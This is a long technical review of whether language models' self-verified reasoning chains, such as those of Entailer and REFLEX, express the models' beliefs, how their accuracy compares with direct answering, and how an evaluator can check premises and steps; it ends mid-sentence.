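A model can assert a claim without relying on it elsewhere. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) describes Gemma and Llama models trained on false facts. When asked for one factual sentence, both asserted the false fact in 11 of 12 cases, while untouched models and models trained on true facts never did. In a separate task where the models chose cards from 300 boards, Gemma chose the card that matched the false fact 26 times, compared with 8 for the version trained on true facts. For Llama, the counts were 3 and 2. Even Gemma's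 increase may only reflect its general drop in accuracy, because the false card made up about a quarter of the wrong choices in both versions.

The best reply to this objection comes from *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026), which tested whether a single number, interpreted as a degree of belief, could predict a model's responses to many different prompts. The test used 500 cases for each of three questions: whether a patient has kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which way the result of a social science experiment went. For each case, a model answered 16 prompts, giving a probability for some and a decision for others, such as whether to accept a bet at given odds.

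If z is the degree of belief, from 0 to 1, the probability that the model takes action j is given by

$$\operatorname{logit}\Pr(a_j = 1 \mid z) = \alpha_j + \beta_j \operatorname{logit}(z), \qquad \beta_j > 0$$

where logit converts a probability to log-odds. The constants α and β can differ between prompts, but z has to be the same for all 16. Since β is positive, a stronger belief always makes the action more likely. A model that answered each prompt on a separate basis would fit this formula badly.

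For highly capable models, the formula ranked held-out responses correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For the best of these models, the answer to one direct question about probability recovered over 90% of this predictive power. Weaker models were less coherent and often required a higher probability before acting when the choice was worded as a bet.

So a direct question seems to be a good measure of belief in the most capable models, at least for decisions like these. The finding gives much weaker support for treating Entailer's "yes" as a measure of belief, because that answer comes from an older 11-billion-parameter model answering school science questions. The study also measured belief as a numerical probability rather than a "true" or "false" answer.

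*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) gives a way to show that a stated probability is not the belief behind a model's choices. If the choices track the truth better than the stated probability can explain, a rational agent who made them must "know more than they say". Smolin and Wilder found this gap was typically small for capable models.

Models can also reject answers they would write themselves. *RankAlign* (2025) measured this mismatch by comparing the scores a model gave answers when generating them with the scores it gave when judging them. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.764 for Gemma-2-2B on a task about which category a thing belongs to. Entailer's filter catches the mismatch in only one direction, because it can't recover beliefs that the model never writes down.

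### Affirming both sides

Kassner and colleagues measured how often Entailer's model contradicts itself. They counted how often the model judged a step's conclusion true when it had judged the premises true. It did so for 85.7% to 88.2% of these steps across three datasets, so it denied the conclusion in roughly one step in eight.

REFLEX's constraint solver raised these figures to about 96%, but the repaired beliefs are those of the whole system, not of the language model alone. In one example, the language model rated the statement that heating ice will leave a puddle as false, and the solver changed the verdict to true. REFLEX's chains can therefore contain statements that the language model itself rates as false.

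Newer models can also affirm conflicting answers to the same question. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, taught eight open models invented facts, such as the name of a cure for a made-up disease. They then trained the models further with a different answer in place of the original. The models gave the new answer when they had to write one, but confirmed both when asked to verify them. Nothing in the training had marked the old answer as wrong.

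Davidson and colleagues found traces of this in commercial models too. For NBA games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 accepted the correct score 80% of the time and rejected an incorrect one 88% of the time. If those judgments are independent, it would accept both the correct score and an incorrect one for the same game about 10% of the time. More reasoning did not solve the problem, because at higher effort OpenAI's models accepted both correct and incorrect statements more often.

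Contradictory answers can also come from a general preference for "yes" or "no". *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) examined this with more than 37,975 question variations. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that the earlier study found a preference for "no" in English, but its own results show a strong preference for "yes" in some models and for "no" in others. A model with a strong preference for "yes" would affirm most premises, true or false, and its chains would still count as truthful in Entailer's sense.

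### Wording, context and the question

A model may accept a premise in one wording or context but not in another. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, asked 21 open models whether true statements were correct, then asked again with 100 other statements placed before each question. Some of those statements were about invented places, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates." After statements like these, the typical model retracted about half of the true city statements it had affirmed. After statements about well-known fictional places, the median retraction rate was only 27%.

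The study also trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, and these retracted less than 8% of true statements. The researchers changed the labels in the probes' training data instead of giving the probes the activations that the added text produced, so this rate is not directly comparable with the rate for the model's answers. It therefore does not establish that the belief survives inside the model while the answer changes.

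Confidence in a statement is also different from the stability of that confidence. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, give the example of a model that is equally confident that Paris is in France and that Oslo is in Norway, but also finds it plausible that Oslo is in Sweden. They define the stability of a belief P as

$$\gamma(P) = \frac{\text{number of statements } x \text{ for which } \Pr(P \mid x) > t}{\text{number of statements } x}$$

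where x ranges over the other statements the model does not reject, and t is the threshold for belief. They estimated these probabilities with probes on 12 models. Confidence explained less than half of the variation in stability. When users challenged pairs of beliefs held with equal confidence, the less stable one shifted more on average in 30 of 36 combinations of model and topic. The differences were small, though, and only 11 were clearly above zero. Entailer's direct score measures confidence alone, so a premise with a score of 0.95 could still be fragile.

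The question may also influence the score. If the scoring input includes the optional question and candidate answer, the score for "A suit of armor is made of metal" may partly reflect how good "a suit of armor" seems as an answer.

Including the question is useful because a premise can be ambiguous without it. For example, "The ball floats" is true of a table tennis ball but false of a steel one. It would be better to have the model write premises that make sense by themselves, such as "A table tennis ball floats in water", and to score them without the question.

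### Beliefs taught by fine-tuning

The scorer was trained partly on crowdworkers' labels, so when it rates a statement true, it may be predicting that a crowdworker would tick "generally true", or reproducing a label from its training data.

Training can easily produce this kind of "yes". In the experiments with invented facts, Davidson and colleagues trained the models only on sentences that stated the facts, never on verification questions. The models still learned to confirm the facts before they could reliably write them.

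All of a model's beliefs come from training, so it is fair for Entailer's definition to count those from the last 20,000 steps as the model's own. But Tafjord and colleagues also present the chains as a way to bring out latent knowledge, and a premise affirmed because of a recent label is weak evidence of such knowledge. Since they released the training data, an evaluator can separate premises that appear in it, including as close paraphrases, from new ones. If the new premises do equally well on the checks below, taught answers are probably not the main explanation for the results.

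### Checks an evaluator can run

An evaluator can run four checks on a sample of winning chains without access to the model's weights. The sample should include chains for wrong answers, where a premise is more likely to have passed by accident.

The simplest test is to paraphrase each premise. For "Metals conduct electricity", the evaluator might also ask about "Electricity can pass through metals" and "Metals are electrical conductors", after checking that the rewordings mean the same thing. If the model affirms one version and denies another, its "yes" depended on the wording. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) cites earlier work in which some paraphrases of political statements flipped a model's verdict. Factual premises may be less sensitive to wording, but the evaluator can measure this directly. A model can also affirm a false premise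 such as "Copper is magnetic" in every wording, so agreement across paraphrases shows only that its answer is stable.

If the model reasons before answering, the evaluator should also run each wording several times. Smolin and Wilder found that, in two models, about half the variation in stated probabilities for the same case depended on which reasoning the model happened to write before answering. A single "yes" may therefore reflect the reasoning in that run more than a stable judgment by the model.

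The next check is to ask about the negation, which has four possible results:

| Premise | Negation | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The model affirms the premise consistently |
| Yes | Yes | It leans towards "yes", or affirms a contradiction |
| No | No | It leans towards "no", or is unsure |
| No | Yes | It denies the premise, which should have failed the filter |

An evaluator can separate a general tendency to answer "yes" or "no" from a real contradiction by asking the same model about statements known to be true or false. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* scores a model by the lower of its accuracy on questions whose answer is "yes" and its accuracy on questions whose answer is "no". A model that always says "yes" therefore scores 0, although its average accuracy on a balanced set would be 50%.

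Negations need careful wording. The opposite of "A belt buckle is sometimes magnetic" is "A belt buckle is never magnetic". A program that inserts "not" might instead produce "A belt buckle is sometimes not magnetic", which can be true at the same time as the original. A model may also misinterpret the word "not", so it helps to try wording the opposite without it, such as "Metals block electricity" as the opposite of "Metals conduct electricity".

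To test how the question influences the scores, the evaluator can score each premise with and without the question. A large difference shows that the question matters, but not whether it biased the score or resolved an ambiguity in the premise. Changing only the candidate answer can help separate these two effects. "Metals conduct electricity" should get the same score whether the candidate answer is the armor or the boot, because its meaning doesn't depend on either.

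Removing a premise tests faithfulness only if the model then scores the shortened step again. In the armor chain, the premises score 0.98 and 0.99, the step has an entailment score of 0.95, and the proof score is 0.92. If the evaluator deletes the premise that armor is made of metal but keeps the old entailment score, the proof score rises to 0.94 because there is one fewer number to multiply. If the model rescores the step and "Metals conduct electricity" still gets 0.95 as the only support for the hypothesis, the missing premise had no effect on the model's judgment of the step, even though it appears in the explanation.

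Even then, a high score doesn't prove that the model ignored the premises. It may have filled in the missing fact from background knowledge, as a human reader would. Testing with an invented material avoids this problem. The model should approve the step from "A suit of armor is made of blorium" and "Blorium conducts electricity" to "A suit of armor conducts electricity", and its score should fall sharply when either premise is missing.

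The evaluator can also forbid the premise and run the whole search again. If the answer changes, the premise was necessary. An unchanged answer doesn't show that the original chain was unfaithful, because the program may have found another good chain.

Across many chains, the share of premises whose removal pushes the entailment score below 0.5 gives a graded measure of the kind Jacovi and Goldberg recommend. It shows how much the scores depend on the premises, but not how the model computes the scores. A step's score could fall merely because, for example, the word "blorium" no longer appears in both premises.

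## Comparing accuracy with direct answering

A fair test compares chaining with direct answering on the same frozen model and the same questions, and keeps those questions out of the model's training. Otherwise a difference in accuracy might come from the model or its training rather than the chains. Tafjord and colleagues met these conditions. They also used one set of training data to teach the model both to score hypotheses and to build chains.

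| | OBQA (500 questions) | QuaRTz (557 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | 75.2% | 74.1% |
| Chains, best configuration | 75.2% | 75.4% |
| Guessing | 25% | 50% |

On OBQA, each method got 376 questions right. On QuaRTz, the chains got 420 right and direct answering 413.

The best configuration sampled six steps for each hypothesis and allowed trees up to three levels deep. Sampling six steps always beat taking the first one the model wrote, but only slightly. Allowing three levels instead of one made no significant difference, and neither did taking the more confident of the direct and chain-based answers.

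The comparison slightly favors the chains, because Tafjord and colleagues tried several configurations on the test questions and compared the best one with a single version of direct answering. Chains also take far more computation. For a four-choice question, a full search to depth 3 needs up to 192 calls to the model, while direct answering needs four. A stricter test would give direct answering a similar number of calls, for example by having the model score a few dozen paraphrases of each hypothesis and averaging the scores.

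### What the equal totals hide

The two methods did not get the same 376 questions right. Tafjord and colleagues found 51 OBQA questions that direct answering got right and the chains got wrong. If these 51 come from the best configuration, the chains must also have got 51 questions right that direct answering got wrong, or the totals would differ. They don't say which configuration the 51 come from, so the figures below are an inference:

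| | Direct answer right | Direct answer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain answer right | 325 | 51 | 376 |
| Chain answer wrong | 51 | 73 | 124 |
| Total | 376 | 124 | 500 |

Building chains therefore changed whether the answer was right on about one question in five, correcting about as many answers as it made wrong. A user who always knew which method to trust would get 427 questions right (85.4%). Choosing between the methods by taking the more confident answer brought no significant gain, so the model's confidence seems to be a poor guide to which method is right.

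Agreement between the methods is a better guide to whether an answer is right. When both chose the same answer, it was right at least 82% of the time (325 out of at most 398), but when they differed, the chain's answer was right at most half the time. A system that already computes both scores could flag the disagreements for a person to check.

The table also gives the uncertainty in the comparison. Questions that both methods got right, or both got wrong, don't affect the difference in accuracy. If b is the number that only direct answering got right, c the number that only the chains got right, and n the total, the 95% margin on the difference is roughly

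$$1.96 \times \frac{\sqrt{b+c}}{n} = 1.96 \times \frac{\sqrt{102}}{500} \approx 0.040$$

The measured difference is zero, but the true difference could be about four percentage points either way. Tafjord and colleagues correctly conclude that there is "no significant accuracy penalty", but a test of this size would probably not have detected a penalty of three points. The margin may be a little wider than four points, because several OBQA questions can depend on the same science fact, and a model that is wrong about that fact may get them all wrong.

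Narrowing the margin to one point would take about 7,800 questions if the methods kept disagreeing at the same rate. OBQA has 5,957 questions, and Entailer trained on none of them, so an evaluator could use the whole set and get a margin of about 1.1 points. At 360 seconds per question, evaluating them all would take 25 days on one GPU. One-level chains, at 80 seconds per question, would take five and a half days.

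On QuaRTz, the chains answered seven more questions correctly than direct answering did. Tafjord and colleagues don't report how often the methods disagreed there, but a lead of seven would be statistically significant only if the methods disagreed on fewer than about ten questions. On OBQA they disagreed on a hundred, so the QuaRTz lead is almost certainly not significant.

### Other measurements of the same model

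TeachMe uses Entailer's model, and Dalvi Mishra and colleagues measured its accuracy on the same questions before any user had corrected it. Direct answering scored exactly as before, but the chains did slightly worse:

| | OBQA | QuaRTz |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | 75.2% | 74.1% |
| TeachMe's chains, no feedback | 72.6% | 73.6% |

Answering from chains got 13 fewer questions right than direct answering on OBQA and three fewer on QuaRTz. Dalvi Mishra and colleagues attribute this mainly to scoring errors, especially on steps, but the search may also have contributed. With no stored facts to start from, TeachMe appears to write only one candidate step for each hypothesis, while Entailer's best configuration samples six. If the model rejects the only step written for a correct answer, that answer has no chain.

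Even the 13-question gap could be due to chance. If TeachMe's chains also missed 51 questions that direct answering got right, they got 38 right that direct answering missed. The gap is 2.6 points, and the margin of error would be 3.7 points.

After simulated users taught TeachMe, its accuracy on QuaRTz rose to 75.9%, and it beat direct answering on both sets. But the comparison is no longer fair, because TeachMe could use the users' facts and direct answering could not. The model can take such facts as context when it scores a hypothesis directly, so an evaluator could give them to both methods.

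Kassner and colleagues compared direct answering by the same model with REFLEX, their system for repairing conflicting verdicts.

| | EntailmentBank (339) | OBQA (500) | QuaRTz (784) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | 79.4% | 74.0% | 80.2% |
| REFLEX | 79.9% | 75.0% | 80.0% |

The differences amount to about two, five and two questions, although REFLEX's graphs of statements and steps had more than 350 nodes per question on average. REFLEX's solver also uses the model's direct verdict on each answer, so the comparison doesn't test chains alone. Even so, the results add to the evidence that more reasoning around this model hardly changes its overall accuracy.

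### Why figures from different papers don't match

Direct answering on OBQA scores 74.0% in the REFLEX comparison and 75.2% in the one Tafjord and colleagues report, although both use the same frozen model and test sets of the same size. REFLEX scores 75.0%, which is one point above its own baseline but 0.2 points below the other. Comparing a method with a baseline from a different paper can therefore give a small difference the wrong sign.

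The papers' results on QuaRTz differ by six points, and they used different questions. Kassner and colleagues used the original test set of 784 questions. The 557 questions come from the original training set, which Dalvi Mishra and colleagues split again so that the teaching and test questions would share topics.

The papers also score answers differently. Kassner and colleagues give partial credit. A system that names two answers, one of them right, gets half a point, and a system that names none gets a quarter of a point on a four-choice question. Weir and colleagues give NELLIE no points when it finds no proof.

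How well options are turned into hypotheses can matter even more. When Weir and colleagues replaced Entailer's converter with GPT-J, a general language model, NELLIE's accuracy fell by more than ten points, partly because GPT-J tended to write true statements even for wrong options. For example, if it turned "a wooden spoon" into "A wooden spoon does not conduct electricity", the wrong option would get a strong proof.

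### A smaller model, and deeper trees

Weir and colleagues reimplemented Entailer's search and ran it with the original 11-billion-parameter model and with a 3-billion-parameter version they trained on the same data. They used questions from EntailmentBank and WorldTree, which both draw on the ARC science exams.

| | EntailmentBank | WorldTree |
|---|---|---|
| Entailer 11B, depth 1 | 71.1% | 74.1% |
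| Entailer 11B, depth 3 | 73.2% | 73.2% |
| Entailer 3B, depth 1 | 64.9% | 47.7% |
| Entailer 3B, depth 3 | 48.7% | 45.2% |
| NELLIE (3B) | 71.4% | 71.4% |

Deeper trees made little difference to the large model's accuracy but lowered the small model's by 16 points on EntailmentBank. Under Entailer's rules, looking for support for a premise can raise a hypothesis's score but never lower it. If the reimplementation follows those rules, the drop must have come from deeper trees raising the scores of wrong answers more than those of right ones.

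A weak scorer makes this likely. Suppose every item in the right answer's chain scores 0.90, for a proof score of 0.73. The wrong answer's chain has one premise at 0.60 and two other items at 0.95, for 0.54, so the right answer wins at depth 1. At depth 3, the program searches for support for the weak premise. If the model writes two false statements and scores each of them and the step at 0.95, the premise rises from 0.60 to 0.86. The wrong answer's proof score then rises to 0.77, above the right answer's 0.73. Support of 0.86 wouldn't raise the right answer's premises, which already score 0.90. Deeper search raises the weakest premises most, and wrong answers probably have more of them.

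Badly scored longer chains can't fully explain the small model's low accuracy on WorldTree, where it scored only 47.7% with one-level chains and extra depth lowered that by just 2.5 points. The model may have learned to judge statements like those in EntailmentBank, which it trained on, better than other kinds. Whatever the cause, the near-tie between chains and direct answering at 11 billion parameters may not hold for a smaller model, so it makes sense to test one-level chains before deeper ones.

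NELLIE was more accurate than the 3B Entailer in every case, even though its leaves have to match recorded facts. Its lead on EntailmentBank was 22.7 points at depth 3 and 6.5 at depth 1. The recorded facts don't account for all of this lead. Weir and colleagues trained NELLIE on extra data and tuned its settings in about 300 trials on EntailmentBank's development questions. They also tried weaker versions of its step checkers, such as one trained only on EntailmentBank, and each lowered accuracy by 3 to 7 points. How well the steps are scored may matter as much as where the facts come from.

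Weir and colleagues compared chain-building systems only with each other, not with direct answering. Kassner and colleagues measured 79.4% for direct answering on EntailmentBank, about six points higher than the 11B model scored with chains in Weir and colleagues' comparison. Using chains may have lowered the model's accuracy, but the difference could also come from the reimplementation, the conversion of the questions or the scoring rules.

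### When a chain helps

Tafjord and colleagues found that chains did particularly well when the model was unsure of a hypothesis but confident in its premises, as in the suit of armor example.

In another example, Kassner and colleagues tested REFLEX on the question of which animal gives live birth. The model judged the hypotheses for both giraffes and spiders true, with more confidence in spiders. To support the giraffe hypothesis, it generated the premises that giraffes are mammals and that mammals give live birth. Its best support for the spider hypothesis was that a spider is a rodent and that rodents give live birth. Generating these premises revealed that the spider hypothesis was weaker, and REFLEX chose the giraffe.

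Backward chaining improves accuracy less on facts that a model can recall directly, such as that Jupiter is the largest planet. Splitting such a fact into two premises doesn't make it easier to judge, and it adds a step that could go wrong.

Chaining can also overturn a correct direct answer when the model has high confidence in a false premise. One question was which reservoir could always provide fresh water. The model correctly rejected river deltas when Kassner and colleagues asked about them directly. But it also had high confidence that a river delta is a kind of water reservoir and that a water reservoir could always provide fresh water. REFLEX used these premises to change the correct answer to a wrong one. Chaining therefore helps if the model is more reliable, not just more confident, about the premises than about the conclusion.

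The NELLIE comparison shows a faint sign of the same pattern. ARC divides its questions into easy and challenge sets. With the 11B model on EntailmentBank, deeper trees raised accuracy from 59.4% to 64.2% on the challenge questions but only from 76.4% to 77.3% on the easy ones. The gain on the challenge set amounts to only about five questions, though.

Recent work on free reasoning, in which a model writes without a set format before answering, gives a better idea of where combining facts helps. *Benchmarking Chinese Commonsense Reasoning with a Multi-hop Reasoning Perspective* (2025) is a good test because it tests models on the separate facts as well as on the question that combines them. It reports that Qwen3 models did about as well on the separate facts with thinking switched off as with it on, but did clearly better on the combined questions with it on. As in the armor case, the model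 has the facts but needs to connect them.

*Can Large Language Models Keep Up?* (2026) tests models on questions about information that arrives in pieces over a long text. Thinking improved results by 15.4% on questions that linked several facts and by 8.0% on counting questions, which only require tracking one thing.

*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) compares accuracy with little or no thinking and with thinking on SimpleQA, which tests recall of single facts, and FRAMES, whose questions need several:

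| | SimpleQA | FRAMES |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1% → 41.4% | 14.6% → 64.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 15.0% → 22.1% | 22.0% → 47.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% → 22.4% | 16.9% → 32.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0% → 25.9% | 50.4% → 52.8% |

Three of the four models gained more on FRAMES. But GPT-5's 50-point gain probably overstates the value of connecting facts. Without much thinking, it answered 14.6% of the questions correctly and hallucinated on 10.4%, so it presumably declined to answer most of the others. With thinking, it answered many more. Thinking also doubled GPT-5's accuracy on single facts, so the Jupiter case doesn't always generalize. Writing about a subject may help a model recall a fact even when it has no facts to combine.

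*WearableQA* (2026), a benchmark of health questions about data from wearable devices, goes against the pattern. Claude Opus 4.6 gained up to 27 points from written reasoning on questions about a single signal, and up to 14 on questions that required combining several. Open-weight models gained only 2 to 3 points on either kind. Interpreting a single signal may already take several steps, so the number of signals is not always a good measure of how much reasoning a question needs.

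### Current models, and what "direct" means now

Entailer's accuracy was respectable for its size in 2022. Tafjord and colleagues cite 57.6% for GPT-3 on OBQA without examples and 65.4% with them. But GPT-3 and PaLM-540B, both much larger than Entailer, had already reached 88.4% and 91.0% when researchers gave them worked examples with reasons and combined several of their answers.

The leading models no longer seem to have published OBQA scores. LLM Reference, a website that collects benchmark results, lists scores for eight models. The highest is 89.6%, from Phi-3.5-MoE, a 2024 model that was given ten examples. More recent scores are available for ARC, the source of EntailmentBank's questions. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) tested 31 models on 1,000 ARC questions. GPT-5, which newer models have since overtaken, answered 98.0% correctly, and GPT-4.1 answered 96.3% correctly.

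School science questions are too easy for a new comparison between chains and direct answering. GPT-5 missed only 20 of 1,000, so a flawless method could gain just two percentage points, and differences that small can come from the wording of the prompt. When *Check The Scoreboard* rephrased its instructions, the ranking of the 31 models on ARC shifted slightly, with a correlation of 0.93 between the two versions.

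Entailer's direct score is the probability of a single word, which leaves no room for reasoning. The models in *Check The Scoreboard* did not answer directly in this sense, because they could write before choosing. Their median response to an ARC question was 122 tokens long, so much of their accuracy may come from reasoning.

How much reasoning appears to help depends heavily on whether the model was kept from reasoning in its "direct" answer. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) found that 16 of 20 published comparisons had done nothing to prevent such reasoning. Many models reason even when told not to; 29 open-weight models asked to show no working still answered at length a third of the time.

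Ariel and colleagues compared two kinds of direct answer. They got requested answers by asking the model for the answer alone, and forced answers by beginning the answer themselves and cutting the model off after a few words. Written reasoning raised the accuracy of the most accurate of their 36 models by 2.7 points over its requested answers and by 16.0 points over its forced answers. In about one in five pairs of models, the model that gained more over requested answers gained less over forced ones.

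Results for small open models may show the same problem. *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that Gemma-4-E2B got 76.2% of 500 ARC-Challenge questions right without a request for reasoning and 76.6% with one, a difference of two questions. But its answers took an average of 1.6 seconds without the request and 0.5 seconds with it. If the model wrote more when it was supposed to answer directly, the similar scores are weak evidence about whether reasoning helps. Some other scores in the evaluation are implausibly low. Phi-4-Reasoning got 26.8%, close to guessing, which suggests that the evaluation program cut off its answers or failed to read them.

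*LogicTree* (2025) found that LAMBADA, which chains backwards over supplied facts and rules, was less accurate than methods that reason forwards. Models made more mistakes per step when reasoning backwards, and they also needed more steps. The extra steps should matter less for Entailer, whose trees have at most three levels, but the higher error rate per step could affect any backward search.

*Evaluation of retrieval-based QA on QUEST-LOFT* (2025) tested whether models answer more accurately if they reason freely before listing their evidence and reasons in fixed fields. Free reasoning helped Gemini 1.5 Flash noticeably, but the stronger Gemini 1.5 Pro did as well or better without it. Both models date from 2024, and they took their evidence from documents instead of from memory. Still, the result suggests that a capable model can put its reasons straight into a fixed form without losing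 accuracy. A weaker model could reason freely before proposing premises, but the finished chain would then leave out some of the reasoning behind them.

### Repeating the comparison

Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison between self-verified chains and direct answering on a current model. Kassner and colleagues expected REFLEX to work with newer models but wrote in 2023 that this was still to be tested. The studies of free reasoning don't make this comparison, because they don't require a model to affirm each premise separately or choose the answer by the chains' scores.

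The main difficulty now is getting a baseline of direct answers that don't rely on reasoning. If a reasoning model can think before it answers "Is it true that a suit of armor conducts electricity?", it may first work out that the armor is metal and that metal conducts electricity. The direct score would then depend on reasoning that the user never sees, and the visible chain would add little. According to Ariel and colleagues, users can no longer switch reasoning off in flagship models.

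An evaluator can still force an open-weight model to give a one-word verdict on each hypothesis, premise and step, which is the closest equivalent to the original test. For a flagship model, the practical comparison is between free reasoning and self-verified chains. This would measure how much accuracy, if any, a user loses when the answer must depend on premises the model has separately affirmed.

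In either case, the questions should be hard enough that direct answering fails fairly often, and most should depend on more than one fact. The evaluator should use a separate set of questions to choose the depth and the number of samples, and should publish the result for each question so that others can count the disagreements. If the two methods disagree on 10% of the questions, detecting a two-point difference in accuracy would take about 960 questions.

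## Checking the quality of the chains

A chain can lead to the right answer and still explain it badly. Accuracy figures don't measure the quality of the explanation, so someone has to read the chains.

### What readers thought of them

Tafjord and colleagues asked six people from their own institute to compare Entailer's chains with explanations by Macaw, their earlier question-answering model. The six read 100 pairs, each made up of a one-step Entailer chain and a Macaw explanation for the correct answer to an OBQA development question. The readers saw each pair in scrambled order and did not know that two systems had written them.

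For each explanation, they answered "yes", "somewhat" or "no" to four questions: whether the conclusion clearly followed from the premises, whether all the premises were correct, whether all the premises were relevant, and whether the explanation did more than reword the conclusion. Then they said which of the two explanations they preferred.

The conclusion clearly followed in over 70% of Entailer's chains, compared with 34% of Macaw's explanations. Readers preferred Entailer 57% of the time and Macaw 23%. They judged about 90% of Entailer's premises correct and only one premise incorrect. Most of the rest were too vague to judge.

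One pair of explanations covers why plants need light to produce glucose. Macaw generated the same sentence twice, that a plant requires sunlight for photosynthesis. Entailer's explanation connects light to glucose by stating that plants require light for photosynthesis and that photosynthesis produces glucose.

Some of Entailer's chains for correct answers are less sound than they look. In one, plants are the source of tomatoes because plants are the source of food and tomatoes are a kind of food. The other answer options were turkeys, cows and chickens, which people also eat, so the same argument would support any of them.

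The model seems to have been more reliable at judging premises than at judging reasoning steps. Readers accepted about 90% of the premises, but in up to 30% of the chains they did not think the conclusion clearly followed.

The study covered only correct answers, although users don't know which answers are correct. A chain for a wrong answer may read just as well. The desert chain, in which scarce water forces plants closer together, would probably get a "yes" on whether its conclusion follows, because only its premise is false.

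It also left out deeper chains, which made up 338 of the 500 in the OBQA accuracy test. If 70% of steps are clear and faults are independent, both steps of a two-step chain are clear only 49% of the time. This is a rough estimate, since lower steps may be easier or harder to follow than the top one.

The readers also didn't see chains from a version of Entailer without the verifier, the two scoring tasks that filter premises and steps. Tafjord and colleagues considered that comparison uninformative because the unfiltered chains would necessarily be worse, and they confirmed this on a sample. But the verifier removes what the model judges bad, and a reader would not always agree. Anyone building such a system also needs to know how much the verifier helps, since scoring takes most of the calls. Macaw has no verifier, but it also differs from Entailer in its training data and format, so Entailer's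 lead over it doesn't measure the value of self-querying.

### Why chains lost to direct answers

Tafjord and colleagues also classified the 51 OBQA questions that the chains got wrong and direct answering got right.

| Cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| False belief | 33% | Plants in a desert grow closer together, because a shortage of water forces them to |
| Faulty question | 20% | The question leaves open whether "animal" includes humans |
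| Near-tautology | 20% | One premise is the conclusion in other words |
| Invalid step | 10% | New leaves begin to grow in fall, because old leaves fall then and new leaves begin to grow |
| Reversed inference | 9% | Cooking requires building a fire, because cooking requires heat and fire can heat things |
| Ignored exception | 8% | Seeds are often found inside a strawberry, because they are often found inside fruits and a strawberry is a fruit |

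The last four are errors of reasoning and add up to 47%, or about 24 questions, against 17 for false beliefs.

In the leaves example, the premises don't establish that the new growth happens in fall. The cooking example infers fire from the need for heat, but an electric stove also provides heat. This kind of reasoning, called abduction, is often useful, as when a doctor infers a disease from its symptoms, but it can't show that fire is required. The strawberry example has two acceptable premises and a step that works for most fruits, but it fails because a strawberry carries its seeds on the outside.

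These proportions may not hold for the chains' other mistakes. The direct answer was right in all 51 cases, so the model often had the knowledge it needed and the chain still produced a wrong answer. False beliefs may be more common among the questions that both methods got wrong, but Tafjord and colleagues did not classify those.

### Near-tautologies

Near-tautologies were the most common reasoning error, and neither of Entailer's checks is designed to catch them. A premise that restates the hypothesis entails it, so the step passes the entailment check, and a model that rates the hypothesis as true will usually rate the restatement as true too. The proof score is then close to the direct score, and the chain adds no evidence.

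A chain that nearly restates its conclusion can still change the answer. Suppose the right answer has a direct score of 0.80 and a real argument with scores of 0.85, 0.85 and 0.90, while the wrong answer has a direct score of 0.70 and a near-tautology with scores of 0.72, 0.99 and 0.99. Direct answering picks the right answer. Multiplying the scores in each chain gives the right answer a proof score of 0.65 and the wrong answer 0.71, so the wrong answer wins. The real argument loses because it has three uncertain scores and the restatement has only one. If the model judged the wrong answer false, the filter would usually prevent this, because the model would reject the restatement too.

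The structural check in *Prove What You Can* catches a claim that cites itself as support, but not one supported by a paraphrase of itself. A builder can test for such restatement by also scoring the step in reverse. If the hypothesis entails a premise and that premise alone entails the hypothesis, the program should discard the step and sample another. The armor chain passes because "A suit of armor conducts electricity" does not entail that metals conduct electricity.

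Some restatements are harder to classify. In one Entailer chain, an animal can hunt by cracking open a shell because it can catch prey that way and catching prey is hunting. This explains what hunting means, but it gives no evidence to a reader who doubts that animals crack shells.

### A stricter standard for steps

The crowdworkers who labelled Entailer's steps answered one broad question about whether the conclusion followed. *Enhancing Systematic Decompositional Natural Language Inference Using Informal Logic* argues that people set the bar for such a question at different heights. Its dataset, RDTE (Recognizing Decompositional Textual Entailment), instead uses criteria from informal logic, the study of everyday arguments. Annotators give ratings from 1 to 5 for four things:

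- **Relevance:** whether the truth of a premise makes a difference to the conclusion. "The earth has oxygen" has a little relevance to "Birds can fly", because birds breathe, but "Birds have wings" has more.
- **Acceptability:** whether the premise is true, or at least acceptable in context.
- **Redundancy:** whether a premise adds anything once the others are in place.
- **Sufficiency:** whether the premises together give enough grounds for the conclusion.

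More than 30 rules connect the ratings. A premise that merely restates the conclusion limits sufficiency to 2, unless another premise explains the change of wording. A false premise limits it to 3, as does a gap that a ten-year-old wouldn't fill from common sense. Gaps that a ten-year-old would fill allow a 4. A step passes if its sufficiency is at least 4.

Four of the paper's authors rated about 1,000 steps, with two people on each. Some steps came from ARC science questions and the rest from HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from Wikipedia articles. The annotators did not rate whether the HotpotQA premises were true, because few people would know, say, an actor's year of birth.

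Before discussing their labels, the two annotators agreed on 79% of steps, compared with 70% for Entailer's labels. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.53, compared with 0.34 for Entailer. The rules probably helped, and so did using four researchers who had practised together instead of crowdworkers.

Only 27% of the steps passed, although GPT-4 and ChatGPT wrote them all. Almost half had an irrelevant premise, and 36% had a redundant one. Some steps argued for wrong answers, which no argument with true premises should support, so 27% understates how often these models could support a right answer. A judge still has to remove the other 73% of the steps.

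### How well models judged the steps

Two figures describe a judge here. Precision is the share of accepted steps that are good, and recall is the share of good steps that it accepts. RDTE combines them in a score that gives precision more weight:

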